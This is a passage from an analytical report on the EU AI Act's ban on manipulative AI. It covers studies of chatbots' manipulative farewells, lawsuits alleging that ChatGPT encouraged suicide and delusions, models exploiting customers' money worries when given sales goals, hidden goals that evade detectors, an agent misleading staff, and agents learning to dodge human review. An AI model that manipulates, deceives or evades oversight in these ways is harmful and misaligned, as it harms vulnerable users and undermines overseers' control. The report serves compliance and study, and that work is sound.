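The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye. Each person was randomly given either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, people stayed for 98 seconds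 and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four replies, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read and rated an exchange. The hint made them no more inclined than a neutral reply did to give up the app or to think that its maker deserved to be sued. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, was therefore also among the least likely to provoke complaints.

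For the ban, this is good evidence of a manipulative technique and of a changed decision, but weak evidence of harm. The hint took up about 82 seconds of people's time. Even if it worked every day and never wore off, that would add up to roughly eight hours a year, which few authorities would call significant. De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement and the risks to companies, not users' sleep, mood or friendships, and their participants were paid to talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot. An authority would need to follow real users for months to find out whether such replies make them dependent, though it might learn this faster from the provider's data on its heaviest users.

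### The lawsuits over deaths

The best-known lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are American and rely mainly on product liability and negligence, so they won't settle what the ban means. But they contain the most detailed arguments so far about whether a chatbot caused a death.

In one early case about a companion app, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the court let part of the case continue. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the app caused his death.

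Most of the attention has since moved to OpenAI. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many plaintiffs say it acted as a confidant. In February 2026, a San Francisco court joined twelve cases for coordinated handling (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December, there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

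The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's design caused the harm. They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and one of their lawyers attributes this to deliberate decisions to put emotional intimacy before safety. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News reports that his family's complaint alleges ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he wrote about suicide.

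Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. But the suits also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent, which is close to the language of the ban.

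OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed his death to misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside product liability law. That argument would not help OpenAI under the ban, which covers AI systems whether a company supplies them as products or services.

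The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts would matter more, because it points to a cause outside the system. It wouldn't settle the question, since someone already at risk can still come to harm through a decision that a chatbot distorted. What the provider could foresee would then matter. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). An authority could cite this as evidence that the company knew about the risk from then on, but would still have to show that ChatGPT had used a prohibited technique.

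An authority would also have an easier task than the families in one respect, because it would only have to show that such harm was reasonably likely, while they have to link ChatGPT to a particular death.

### People who never used the agent

The ban covers harm to "another person", so the victim need not have interacted with the agent. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her, according to Fortune (2025). His own estate has brought a separate case, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed it to continue in April 2026. An authority enforcing the ban could likewise examine the two deaths separately and would need to show a causal link to only one.

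A user's crime does not automatically break the link between the agent and the harm. The Commission's examples of physical harm include a chatbot that incites people to violence. But the crime does make it harder to prove that the harm was foreseeable. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

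That defence is weaker if the company had a warning. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, victims' families sued OpenAI for not reporting the shooter, whose account had been flagged for planning gun violence. The families also fault ChatGPT for failing to challenge the shooter (Michigan Public, 2026). Later suits allege that public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the authorities. OpenAI disputes that allegation, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

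Even if the families are right, much of this would fall outside the ban. The ban covers techniques that an AI system uses on someone, but people made the decision not to call the police. A chatbot's failure to object to a plan is also hard to describe as manipulation. The allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions about his mother fits the ban better, because the system is accused of actively influencing him.

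### Small losses, several agents and late harm

Agents can repeat a simple deception on a very large scale. For example, an agent could mislead 200,000 customers into each buying a useless €12 warranty. Together they would lose €2.4 million, but nobody would lose more than €12. The guidelines leave it unclear whether this harm is significant. They treat the number of victims as relevant to significance, but also say that the individual effects should always be "material and significant". The recital that explains the ban mentions harm that accumulates over time, but not across people.

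The company therefore has the better argument under the current guidelines. An authority could reply that the Act separately protects a "group of persons", and that these words would add little if each member had to suffer significant harm alone. That reply is reasonable, but the Commission's call for a narrow reading of Article 5 weakens it.

Repeated losses to one person are easier to assess. If the same trick costs a customer €12 a month for five years, the assessor can treat it as a loss of €720.

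Harm can also build up across agents that belong to different companies. In another invented case, a woman has €250 a month to spare. Three lenders' agents each use a false deadline to sell her a loan that costs €110 a month. She could afford any two of the loans, so each lender can truthfully say that its own was affordable, but the third brings her payments to €330 and she starts to default.

The Commission's "context" factor helps here because it includes the person's existing situation and the combined effect of several actions. The nature protection law behind the two judgments it cites similarly requires authorities to assess a project's effects in combination with those of other projects. If the third agent had access to the woman's bank account, its provider could foresee that another loan would ruin her financially. The first lender has a much stronger defence, because nothing showed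 that two more loans would follow. If none of the agents could see the others' loans, the ban might apply to nobody, even though all three had lied. An authority's best remaining argument would be that lenders can foresee that people who are short of money often borrow from several lenders.

A company that runs several agents should not benefit from dividing the work among them. One agent might collect information about a customer's fears, another might write to her and a third might take the payment, and each may look harmless on its own. If they work towards one goal under one company's control, it makes sense to assess them as a single system.

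Some harm appears long after the conversation. Suppose an agent misleads a 45-year-old into moving €40,000 of pension savings to a fund whose fees are 1.5 percentage points higher. In the first year this costs him about €600. If the savings would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and now grow by 3.5%, he will have about €26,500 less after 20 years. The assessor doesn't have to wait for the full loss, because the guidelines don't make the ban depend on when the harm appears, and this loss is foreseeable on the first day with simple arithmetic.

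Psychological harm that appears late is harder to attribute. If someone becomes isolated two years after starting to use an AI companion, a lost job or a bereavement may explain it just as well, and the provider may have replaced the model several times. Good conversation records would help, but an authority would probably learn more by comparing many users than by reconstructing one person's life.

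### Whether the threshold is too high

The requirement of significant harm leaves a great deal of manipulation outside the ban. The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied are common and effective, and most would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a). A company could manipulate its customers indefinitely if it never took much from any of them. One can also object in principle that the ban is supposed to protect people's free choice, yet losing that choice doesn't count as harm unless someone also loses health or money.

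The main defence of the significant-harm threshold is that Article 5 bans a practice outright and carries the Act's highest fines. Without the threshold, those fines could apply to a shop whose agent exaggerated how quickly a lamp was selling. Other laws can deal with lesser manipulation, and EU consumer law in particular has no such threshold. The words "reasonably likely" also make the threshold somewhat easier to meet, because an authority can act before anyone is harmed.

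This reply is convincing for sales agents, but less so elsewhere. Consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses, whereas the ban protects anyone, including an employee whose manager uses an agent to talk her out of a complaint. If the harm to her is not significant enough for the ban to apply, she may have no equivalent protection against the manipulation itself.

A high bar for a single harm seems justified given the penalties. The bar is harder to defend when an agent takes €12 each from 200,000 people, because the company acts on a large scale, gains a lot and causes a large total loss, and the ban fails to apply only because that loss is split among many victims. The Commission could fix much of this without changing the Act by stating in its next review of the guidelines that small losses to many people can add up to significant harm to a group.

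## What providers and deployers should do to stay outside the ban

Precautions can determine whether the ban covers an agent that manipulated someone by accident, but they don't help a company that wants its agent to manipulate people. Under the Commission's guidelines, precautions affect both whether accidental manipulation counts as "incidental" and whether the company did enough about harm it could have foreseen.

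The European Commission encourages companies to explain how a system works and what it can't do, and to give users enough control to decide freely. It also recommends complying with other relevant laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum agrees can help demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Finally, the Commission recommends following industry standards and good professional practice.

This advice leaves most of the detail open, and the European standards meant to support the Act have been a weak guide for agents. Most were still confidential drafts in April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. They also spell out the requirements for high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. A company therefore has to work out many of its precautions itself. It should keep evidence that they work, because the Commission expects providers' safeguards to be "effective and verifiable".

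### Listing the agent's actions and the people they affect

Nannini and colleagues think a provider should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An agent's legal risks depend on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. Its design reveals little about those risks, because most agents have much the same design, a language model that calls tools.

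For the furniture shop's debt-collection agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Action | People affected | How manipulation could lead to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a payment reminder | The customer and her household | A false court date makes her pay with her rent money |
| Changes a payment plan | The customer and anyone who guaranteed the debt | Pressure makes her accept instalments she can't afford |
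| Reads her earlier messages | The customer | The agent writes when she is most anxious |

A small team could probably write such a list in a few days, but someone has to update it whenever the agent gets a new tool. The list is incomplete if the agent's records contain an action that isn't on it, or if a complaint comes from someone nobody had considered, such as a customer's mother who guaranteed the debt.

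### Choosing what to reward

Rewarding an agent only for sales favors any tactic that produces sales. Suppose an honest version of the shop's sales agent sells 20 sofas per 100 customers, of which 2 are returned, and a pushier version sells 26, of which 10 are returned. The pushier version scores higher if the shop rewards sales, but the honest version scores higher, by 18 to 16, if the shop rewards sofas that customers keep.

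Counting returns only partly corrects the problem, though. If customers returned only 5 of the pushy version's sofas, that version would win again, by 21 to 18. This could easily happen, because people often keep what they were manipulated into choosing, as the e-book experiment showed.

| Reward | What the agent may learn | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sales closed or money collected | False deadlines, hidden fees | Complaints and legal risk |
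| Time spent chatting | Delaying goodbyes, encouraging dependence | Legal risk, especially for companion apps |
| Purchases kept after 60 days | Less pressure, but perhaps also ways to discourage returns | Results arrive two months late |
| Customers can state the price and terms afterwards | Clear explanations | Surveys, and probably fewer sales |

The last measure is closest to what the ban protects, which is people's ability to make an informed decision. A sensible shop would combine it with purchases that customers keep, and treat a false statement as a failure that no number of sales can offset. If sales rise together with cancellations, or rise mostly among customers who are short of money, the agent is probably learning the wrong thing from its reward.

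Deployers who never train a model still face this choice, because they write the agent's instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models sales goals that went against the models' own advice. With no goal, nine open-weight models steered customers towards the seller's option in 13.9% of replies. Adding one sentence that told them to get the customer to choose that option raised the figure to 54.1%. It reached 69.3% when the instructions also offered 100 points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The experiment can't separate the effects of these last two additions.

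The open-weight models also pushed the goal more often when the instructions added that management and the legal team had approved it, doing so in 62.5% of replies. Some models cited the approval to persuade customers, and one talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

### Testing before release

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first systematic tests for manipulative chatbots. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six "dark patterns", some written by the researchers and the rest generated by language models. Each tested model answered every prompt once. Three of the tested models then judged whether the pattern appeared in each reply, including their own, and human experts reviewed samples of the results. The judges may not have been neutral, since Gemini rated Gemini models' replies as less biased towards Google's products than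 the other two judges did.

Across 14 models, the patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Flattering agreement with the user's views was the rarest, at 13%.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a current agent would breach the ban. Newer models have replaced all 14, and the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% is not a rate for ordinary use. One of the six categories, a willingness to write harmful content on request, often doesn't involve manipulating the user. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without tools or the private instructions companies give them. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a newer test with 401 examples in seven categories of harm, also assesses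 how strong the manipulation is and whom it affects, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how harm works and develops.

The test by Jiang and colleagues is more useful for a sales agent because it includes a seller's goal. It works as follows:

1. The researchers ask a model to choose between two options 20 times, with no goal, and keep the scenario only if the model clearly prefers one.
2. They make the other option the seller's goal and put it in the model's private instructions.
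3. A simulated customer mentions a vulnerability, such as being short of money. In a matched version, the customer mentions the opposite.
4. Two language models judge whether each reply pushes the seller's option and whether it uses what the customer disclosed as a reason or as pressure.

In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it was given no goal. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

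To measure targeting, the researchers subtract the change for the matched customers from the change for the vulnerable ones. If a goal raised exploitation from 2% to 20% among customers short of money, and from 1% to 8% among those with plenty, the targeting effect would be 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. The actual results with an openly stated goal varied enormously between models:

| Model | Replies pushing the seller's option | Targeting of customers short of money |
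|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 54.1% | 10.4 points |
| Three Gemini models | 86.5% to 91.4% | 21.6 points for the newest |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.3% | −6.7 points |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2.1% or less | No significant targeting |

A provider that chooses a model without running such a test may pick one that readily uses customers' money worries to sell to them. The result for GPT-6.1-sol also weakens any claim that manipulation is unavoidable with current technology. However, the test covers only single replies to a choice between two options, and it measures what a model writes rather than what customers then do.

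### Conduct that short tests miss

An agent may write to the same customer for weeks, and a test of single replies can't detect pressure that builds across messages. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes 116 conversations of 20 turns each with models that researchers had deliberately made harmful. These models' safety scores fell significantly after the second turn, a decline that a short test could miss. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models get worse as a conversation goes on, since the unmodified models' scores stayed high throughout.

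An agent's behaviour can also depend on where it is deployed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the month-long first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and misled staff. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These trials did not test for manipulation, but a provider that had tested the system only in its own offices would have misjudged how it behaved elsewhere.

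A better test would run the agent through several simulated weeks, with copies of its real tools and with customers who object, fall silent or mention an illness. This takes many runs. If an agent seriously manipulates one customer in 1,000, a test with 300 customers has a 74% chance of missing it (0.999^300). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 customers.

People can't read that many exchanges, so a provider will probably use a language model to judge them, and the provider has to check that model's judgements too. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human judgements on 499 replies to validate their model judge. They also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than in those with real participants. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

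A test cannot ethically cause significant harm to real people, so a provider has to estimate the risk of such harm from how the agent behaves and from its customers' circumstances. If customers report a tactic that never appeared in testing, the test was probably too short or too unlike real use.

### Limits, approval and disclosure

Some limits work best outside the language model. Nannini and colleagues use the term "privilege minimization" for giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and they want something other than the model to enforce this. For example, the shop's mail software could take every due date from the accounts and block any mention of court unless a case number exists, so the agent can't send an invented court date. The shop loses some flexibility and has to deal with honest messages that the software blocks by mistake.

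Human approval takes more staff time. If the agent sends 2,000 messages a day and each takes a minute to check, approving them all would take about 33 hours a day. If the shop reviews only the 3% that mention legal action, change a payment plan or go to a customer in distress, and spends two minutes on each, the reviews would take two hours a day.

Approval can become a formality. If an employee approves 60 messages in ten minutes, or rejects none for months, the shop should add a few messages with known errors to see whether anyone catches them. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may lead agents to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for quick results might learn to avoid words that trigger a review.

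The shop should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, which the Act separately requires in most cases. It should also tell them whom the agent works for and whether anyone pays it a commission. Disclosure costs little apart from some lost sales, but it may not change many decisions. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to how many people chose a promoted book. The shop can check whether customers understood the disclosure by asking them afterwards whom they thought the agent served, and the disclosure has failed if many say it was a neutral adviser.

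### Keeping records

Records should let someone outside the team reconstruct what information the agent had, what it did and what happened next. The shop should record the model version, the agent's instructions, the customer data it retrieved, every message it sent or received, each tool use and any human approval. It should link these records to later events such as payments, returns and complaints, since a transcript alone can't show whether a lie led to harm.

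The instructions are especially important. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell from a reply whether a model was following a seller's goal. When the model had orders to hide the goal, the software did little better than guessing, and two people who judged 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on examples of hidden goals helped the software considerably, but an authority with only the conversation might still wrongly suspect a shop that had set no such goal. A dated copy of the instructions would show whether the shop had set one.

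Storing text is cheap, but protecting sensitive conversations, deleting them on time and controlling who can read them costs more. A company can test its records by picking one sale from three months ago and asking an employee who wasn't involved to reconstruct it within a day. If the employee can't tell which version of the model wrote the messages, the records are inadequate.

### Correcting changes after release

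An agent's behaviour can change because the provider updates the model, the deployer edits the instructions, or the agent stores tactics that worked in its memory. The company can rerun a fixed set of test conversations after every update and at regular intervals. Suppose the agent made 2 false statements in 1,000 test conversations in January and 11 in March. If nothing had changed, 11 or more of the 13 false statements would fall in March only about 1% of the time (92/8,192), so the company should investigate.

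Providers and deployers should also monitor real conversations rather than rely on complaints, because manipulated customers often don't notice the manipulation. In the same study, the best software for spotting sales pitches that exploited a customer's disclosures was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% at most for language models without special training. Even at 83% accuracy, the software would raise many false alarms when exploitation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 sales pitches were exploitative and the software erred equally often in both directions, it would flag 83 of them along with 1,683 harmless ones. It also missed 14% to 30% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the kind of vulnerability, so human reviewers should give priority to conversations with vulnerable customers.

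When a check finds manipulation, the company should restrict the agent or return to an earlier version, identify the affected customers and correct what the agent told them. A long gap between the first bad message and its discovery suggests that monitoring is too weak. If the problem returns after the next update, the company probably didn't change the reward or instructions that caused it.

Correction is much harder if nobody can trace why an agent's behaviour changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Part of the difficulty is that the Act distinguishes adaptation the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", a change that can require a new assessment. A provider that can't reconstruct what changed can't show which of the two occurred. This conclusion comes from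 legal analysis rather than experiments, and it depends on how well providers can trace changes, which better records could improve.

### Agents that are not high-risk

That conclusion doesn't apply to the furniture shop's agent, which probably isn't high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that agents aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight once the postponed rules apply. The provider of an agent that sells sofas has none of these duties, even though that agent may be more likely to manipulate people.

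This leaves a gap in how the Act prevents manipulation. The European Commission expects the high-risk duties to help keep systems from falling under the ban, but those duties don't apply to an ordinary sales agent, which is subject to the same ban. The shop could run its agent for years without keeping records or testing it, and face questions only after a complaint.

The ban may give a large company with a legal department a strong incentive to take precautions, since without them it loses its best arguments when something goes wrong. It is less likely to influence a small company that has never heard of Article 5(1)(a), and missing records also make it harder for an authority to prove a breach. A careful company can voluntarily follow the high-risk rules on risk management, logging and oversight, in proportion to what its agent can do.

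### What the Code of Practice asks of the largest models

The model inside a sales agent may face closer supervision than the agent itself. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks they must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

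For each risk, the maker describes scenarios in which it could arise in real-world settings (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The maker then gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the risk. If the risk exceeds limits set in advance, the maker has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The maker carries out the full process at least before release, runs lighter tests at other points and monitors the model after release. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release and notify it of serious incidents.

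Following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the Act's rules on those models, so it can't prove that an agent complies with the ban. Model makers may show in other ways that they meet their duties under the Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

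Google gave an example of such testing in 2025, when it included results on harmful manipulation in the model card published with Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues later added figures on manipulative tactics and detailed results by subject and country. They suggest that the model may have influenced people least on health topics partly because of its built-in safeguards on those topics, so a good result in one field is weak evidence about another.

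Google DeepMind (2026) has also introduced an "exploratory" warning level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. That level is meant for much larger harms than a customer losing her rent money because of a false deadline. A model can stay below it and still manipulate customers once a shop gives it a sales target, so the shop and its supplier have to test the finished agent themselves.

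## How authorities investigate and punish a breach

Companies have had to obey the ban since 2 February 2025, but authorities gained their enforcement powers in stages. They could impose fines from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024). The procedure for making a company correct or withdraw a system applied only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) treats that day as the start of enforcement for all the prohibited practices.

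The delay does not make earlier manipulation lawful. A company that manipulated customers in spring 2025 could contest a fine by arguing that no penalties applied yet. That argument is much weaker for conduct in spring 2026, because the penalties already existed and only the procedure was missing.

### Who may complain

The customer who lost her flat because the furniture shop's agent invented a court date can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. Her sister, a consumer group or a rival shop could also complain. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page gives this right to any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. Letting others complain is useful because people often don't notice that an agent has manipulated them.

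The authority has to take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't oblige it to open a case. The article also doesn't entitle the customer to compensation, so she would have to rely on other laws to get money back.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, has its own online complaint form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a complaint must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The office may pass the complaint to a national authority. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with providers. This channel may be more useful for enforcing the ban, because an employee may have seen the agent's sales target and test results, which a customer has not seen.

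### Which authority is in charge of an agent

Which authority investigates an agent depends mainly on who developed the model inside it. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose underlying general-purpose model was developed by the system's provider or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

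The office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities supervise all other deployers.

| The agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an unrelated shop that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| Comes from the company that made the model | AI Office | National authority |
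| Is built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office | National authority |

The AI Office would supervise OpenAI's Dots, assuming they run on OpenAI's own models. A national authority would supervise the furniture shop's agent if the shop built it on someone else's model. If a software company replaced a rented model with one of its own, supervision would move from the national authority to the AI Office, even if customers noticed no difference.

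The same-company rule has exceptions for AI systems related to products under certain EU safety laws, such as toys, and for systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. The exceptions also cover some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They don't apply to systems built into very large platforms. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions.

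Under the second row of the table, responsibility for one incident can fall to two authorities. If the shop rents its agent from the company that made the model, the national authority can investigate the shop's instructions but cannot act against that company. The authority has to send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and gives sufficient grounds for suspicion. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. During that time, the authority may not know whether the agent lied because of its training, and the office may not know what the shop told the agent to do.

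The arrangement still makes sense because few national authorities could examine a leading company's model properly, and 27 separate investigations of the same agent would waste time. But a deployer's part in the breach is hard to judge without knowing the provider's, so the two authorities will have to share evidence early to reach consistent results.

### What investigators may demand

According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, a market surveillance authority can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. It can also carry out inspections under the EU's general law on market surveillance, which was written for physical products.

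The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office the same powers and specified several of them. A company may ignore a "simple request" from the office for information, though any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff about what they find. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary.

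The office has two further powers that are especially useful for investigating agents. It can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, and to keep all the data and documents needed for the assessment. Lawmakers describe these powers as additional to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority. A national authority may therefore need a basis in national law to stop a shop from deleting its agent's logs.

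The office can use most of these powers before it formally opens an investigation. Once it has opened one, the company can offer commitments, such as no longer rewarding its agent for sales alone. If the office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes without a finding of a breach. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if it supplied incorrect information or if the facts change materially.

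Commitments could protect customers much sooner than litigation, which can take years. But they would leave the hardest legal questions open, such as whether "purposefully" requires human intent, because no court would rule on them. Without commitments, the office sends the company its preliminary findings before adopting a decision, which the company can challenge before the Court of Justice.

### Correction and withdrawal

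A national authority doesn't have to wait for a fine before it stops an agent. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out a procedure for AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates the system once it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents such a risk. It pays particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
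3. If the problem extends beyond one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other states. The company has to correct every affected system that it has made available in the EU.
4. If the company does too little, the authority imposes provisional measures on its own market, such as a prohibition or a withdrawal, and notifies the Commission and the other states.
5. If nobody objects within 30 days, the measures count as justified, and authorities elsewhere have to take appropriate restrictive measures too. For breaches of other rules the period is three months.

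If another state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure violates EU law, the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, the Commission has 60 days to do so in cases about prohibited practices, instead of the usual six months. The 60 days run from the original notification, so an objection on the 29th day leaves the Commission only 31 days to consult and decide. If it finds the measure justified, all member states must ensure appropriate restrictions on the system. If not, the state that acted must withdraw its measure.

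These deadlines are short by the standards of EU law. A company that ignores an order could face restrictions throughout the EU about 51 days (three weeks plus 30 days) after the authority's finding if no one objects, or about 81 days if someone does. But the initial evaluation has no deadline, and for a manipulative agent it will probably be the longest step.

The procedure probably covers agents that only cost people money, though a company could argue that they present no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, applies the procedure to prohibited systems in general, and the shorter deadlines for Article 5 would make little sense if many breaches of Article 5 fell outside the procedure.

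Withdrawing an agent from the market stops further supply, which works well against a software company that sells one agent to 500 shops. If a shop built its agent for its own use, there is no supply to stop, so the authority would have to order a change in how the agent works, such as blocking every mention of court unless a case exists, or make the shop take it out of service.

### Fines

A breach of the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, lists lower maximum fines of €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

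The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two amounts. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, it is the lower one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page. The AI Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise, but only for the less serious breaches. A small mid-cap that breaches the ban still faces the higher limit.

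| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small furniture shop | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized chain | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Multinational | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The third row looks odd because the small mid-cap risks 35% of its turnover, five times the multinational's share. A chain whose turnover grew from €40 million to €60 million and that lost its status as a medium-sized enterprise would see its maximum fine rise from €2.8 million to €35 million. Lawmakers may have thought that the worst practices deserve no discount, but that reasoning would also apply to the smaller companies that get one.

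In practice the jump should be smaller, because these amounts are only maximums. The Act requires penalties to be proportionate, and member states must consider the economic viability of small mid-caps as well as smaller companies. Member states can also provide for warnings and non-monetary measures.

The same limits should apply when the AI Office imposes the fine, although the drafting is open to argument. The AI Omnibus lets the office impose penalties in accordance with Article 99(3) to (7), and Article 99(3) sets the 7% ceiling. But the Omnibus then places "infringement of any applicable provision" under the 3% ceiling, and a company could argue that this includes the ban. The better reading is that the phrase covers provisions with no ceiling of their own. Article 99(3) deals only with prohibited practices, so the reference to it would otherwise have no purpose.

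The office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make it answer questions, admit inspectors or obey a decision. For the multinational in the table, that is about €1.4 million a day. The office has five years to act, counted from the end of the breach if it was continuous. The money goes to the EU's general budget.

### What else the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and says that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. The ban continued to apply. The postponed duties include keeping logs, so an authority investigating a manipulative recruitment agent before December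 2027 may find that nobody had to record what the agent did.

The new prohibitions on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. (The guide counts them as two prohibitions, for a total of ten, while the Commission's overview counts them as one.)

Authorities will find these much easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour was distorted or that significant harm followed, because producing the material is itself the wrong. Where the provider didn't intend such output, investigators can often test whether it is reproducible by repeating the same kind of request and recording the output.

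### Why evidence about agents is hard to secure

An authority learns much less about a manipulative agent by repeating a request. The shop's agent may have invented the court date because of the customer's earlier messages, a note in its memory and the sales target that month. Language models also usually vary their answers at random. Even if investigators recreate the conversation exactly, an agent that tells the lie once in 200 attempts on average has a 61% chance of never telling it in 100 runs (0.995^100). They would need about 600 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

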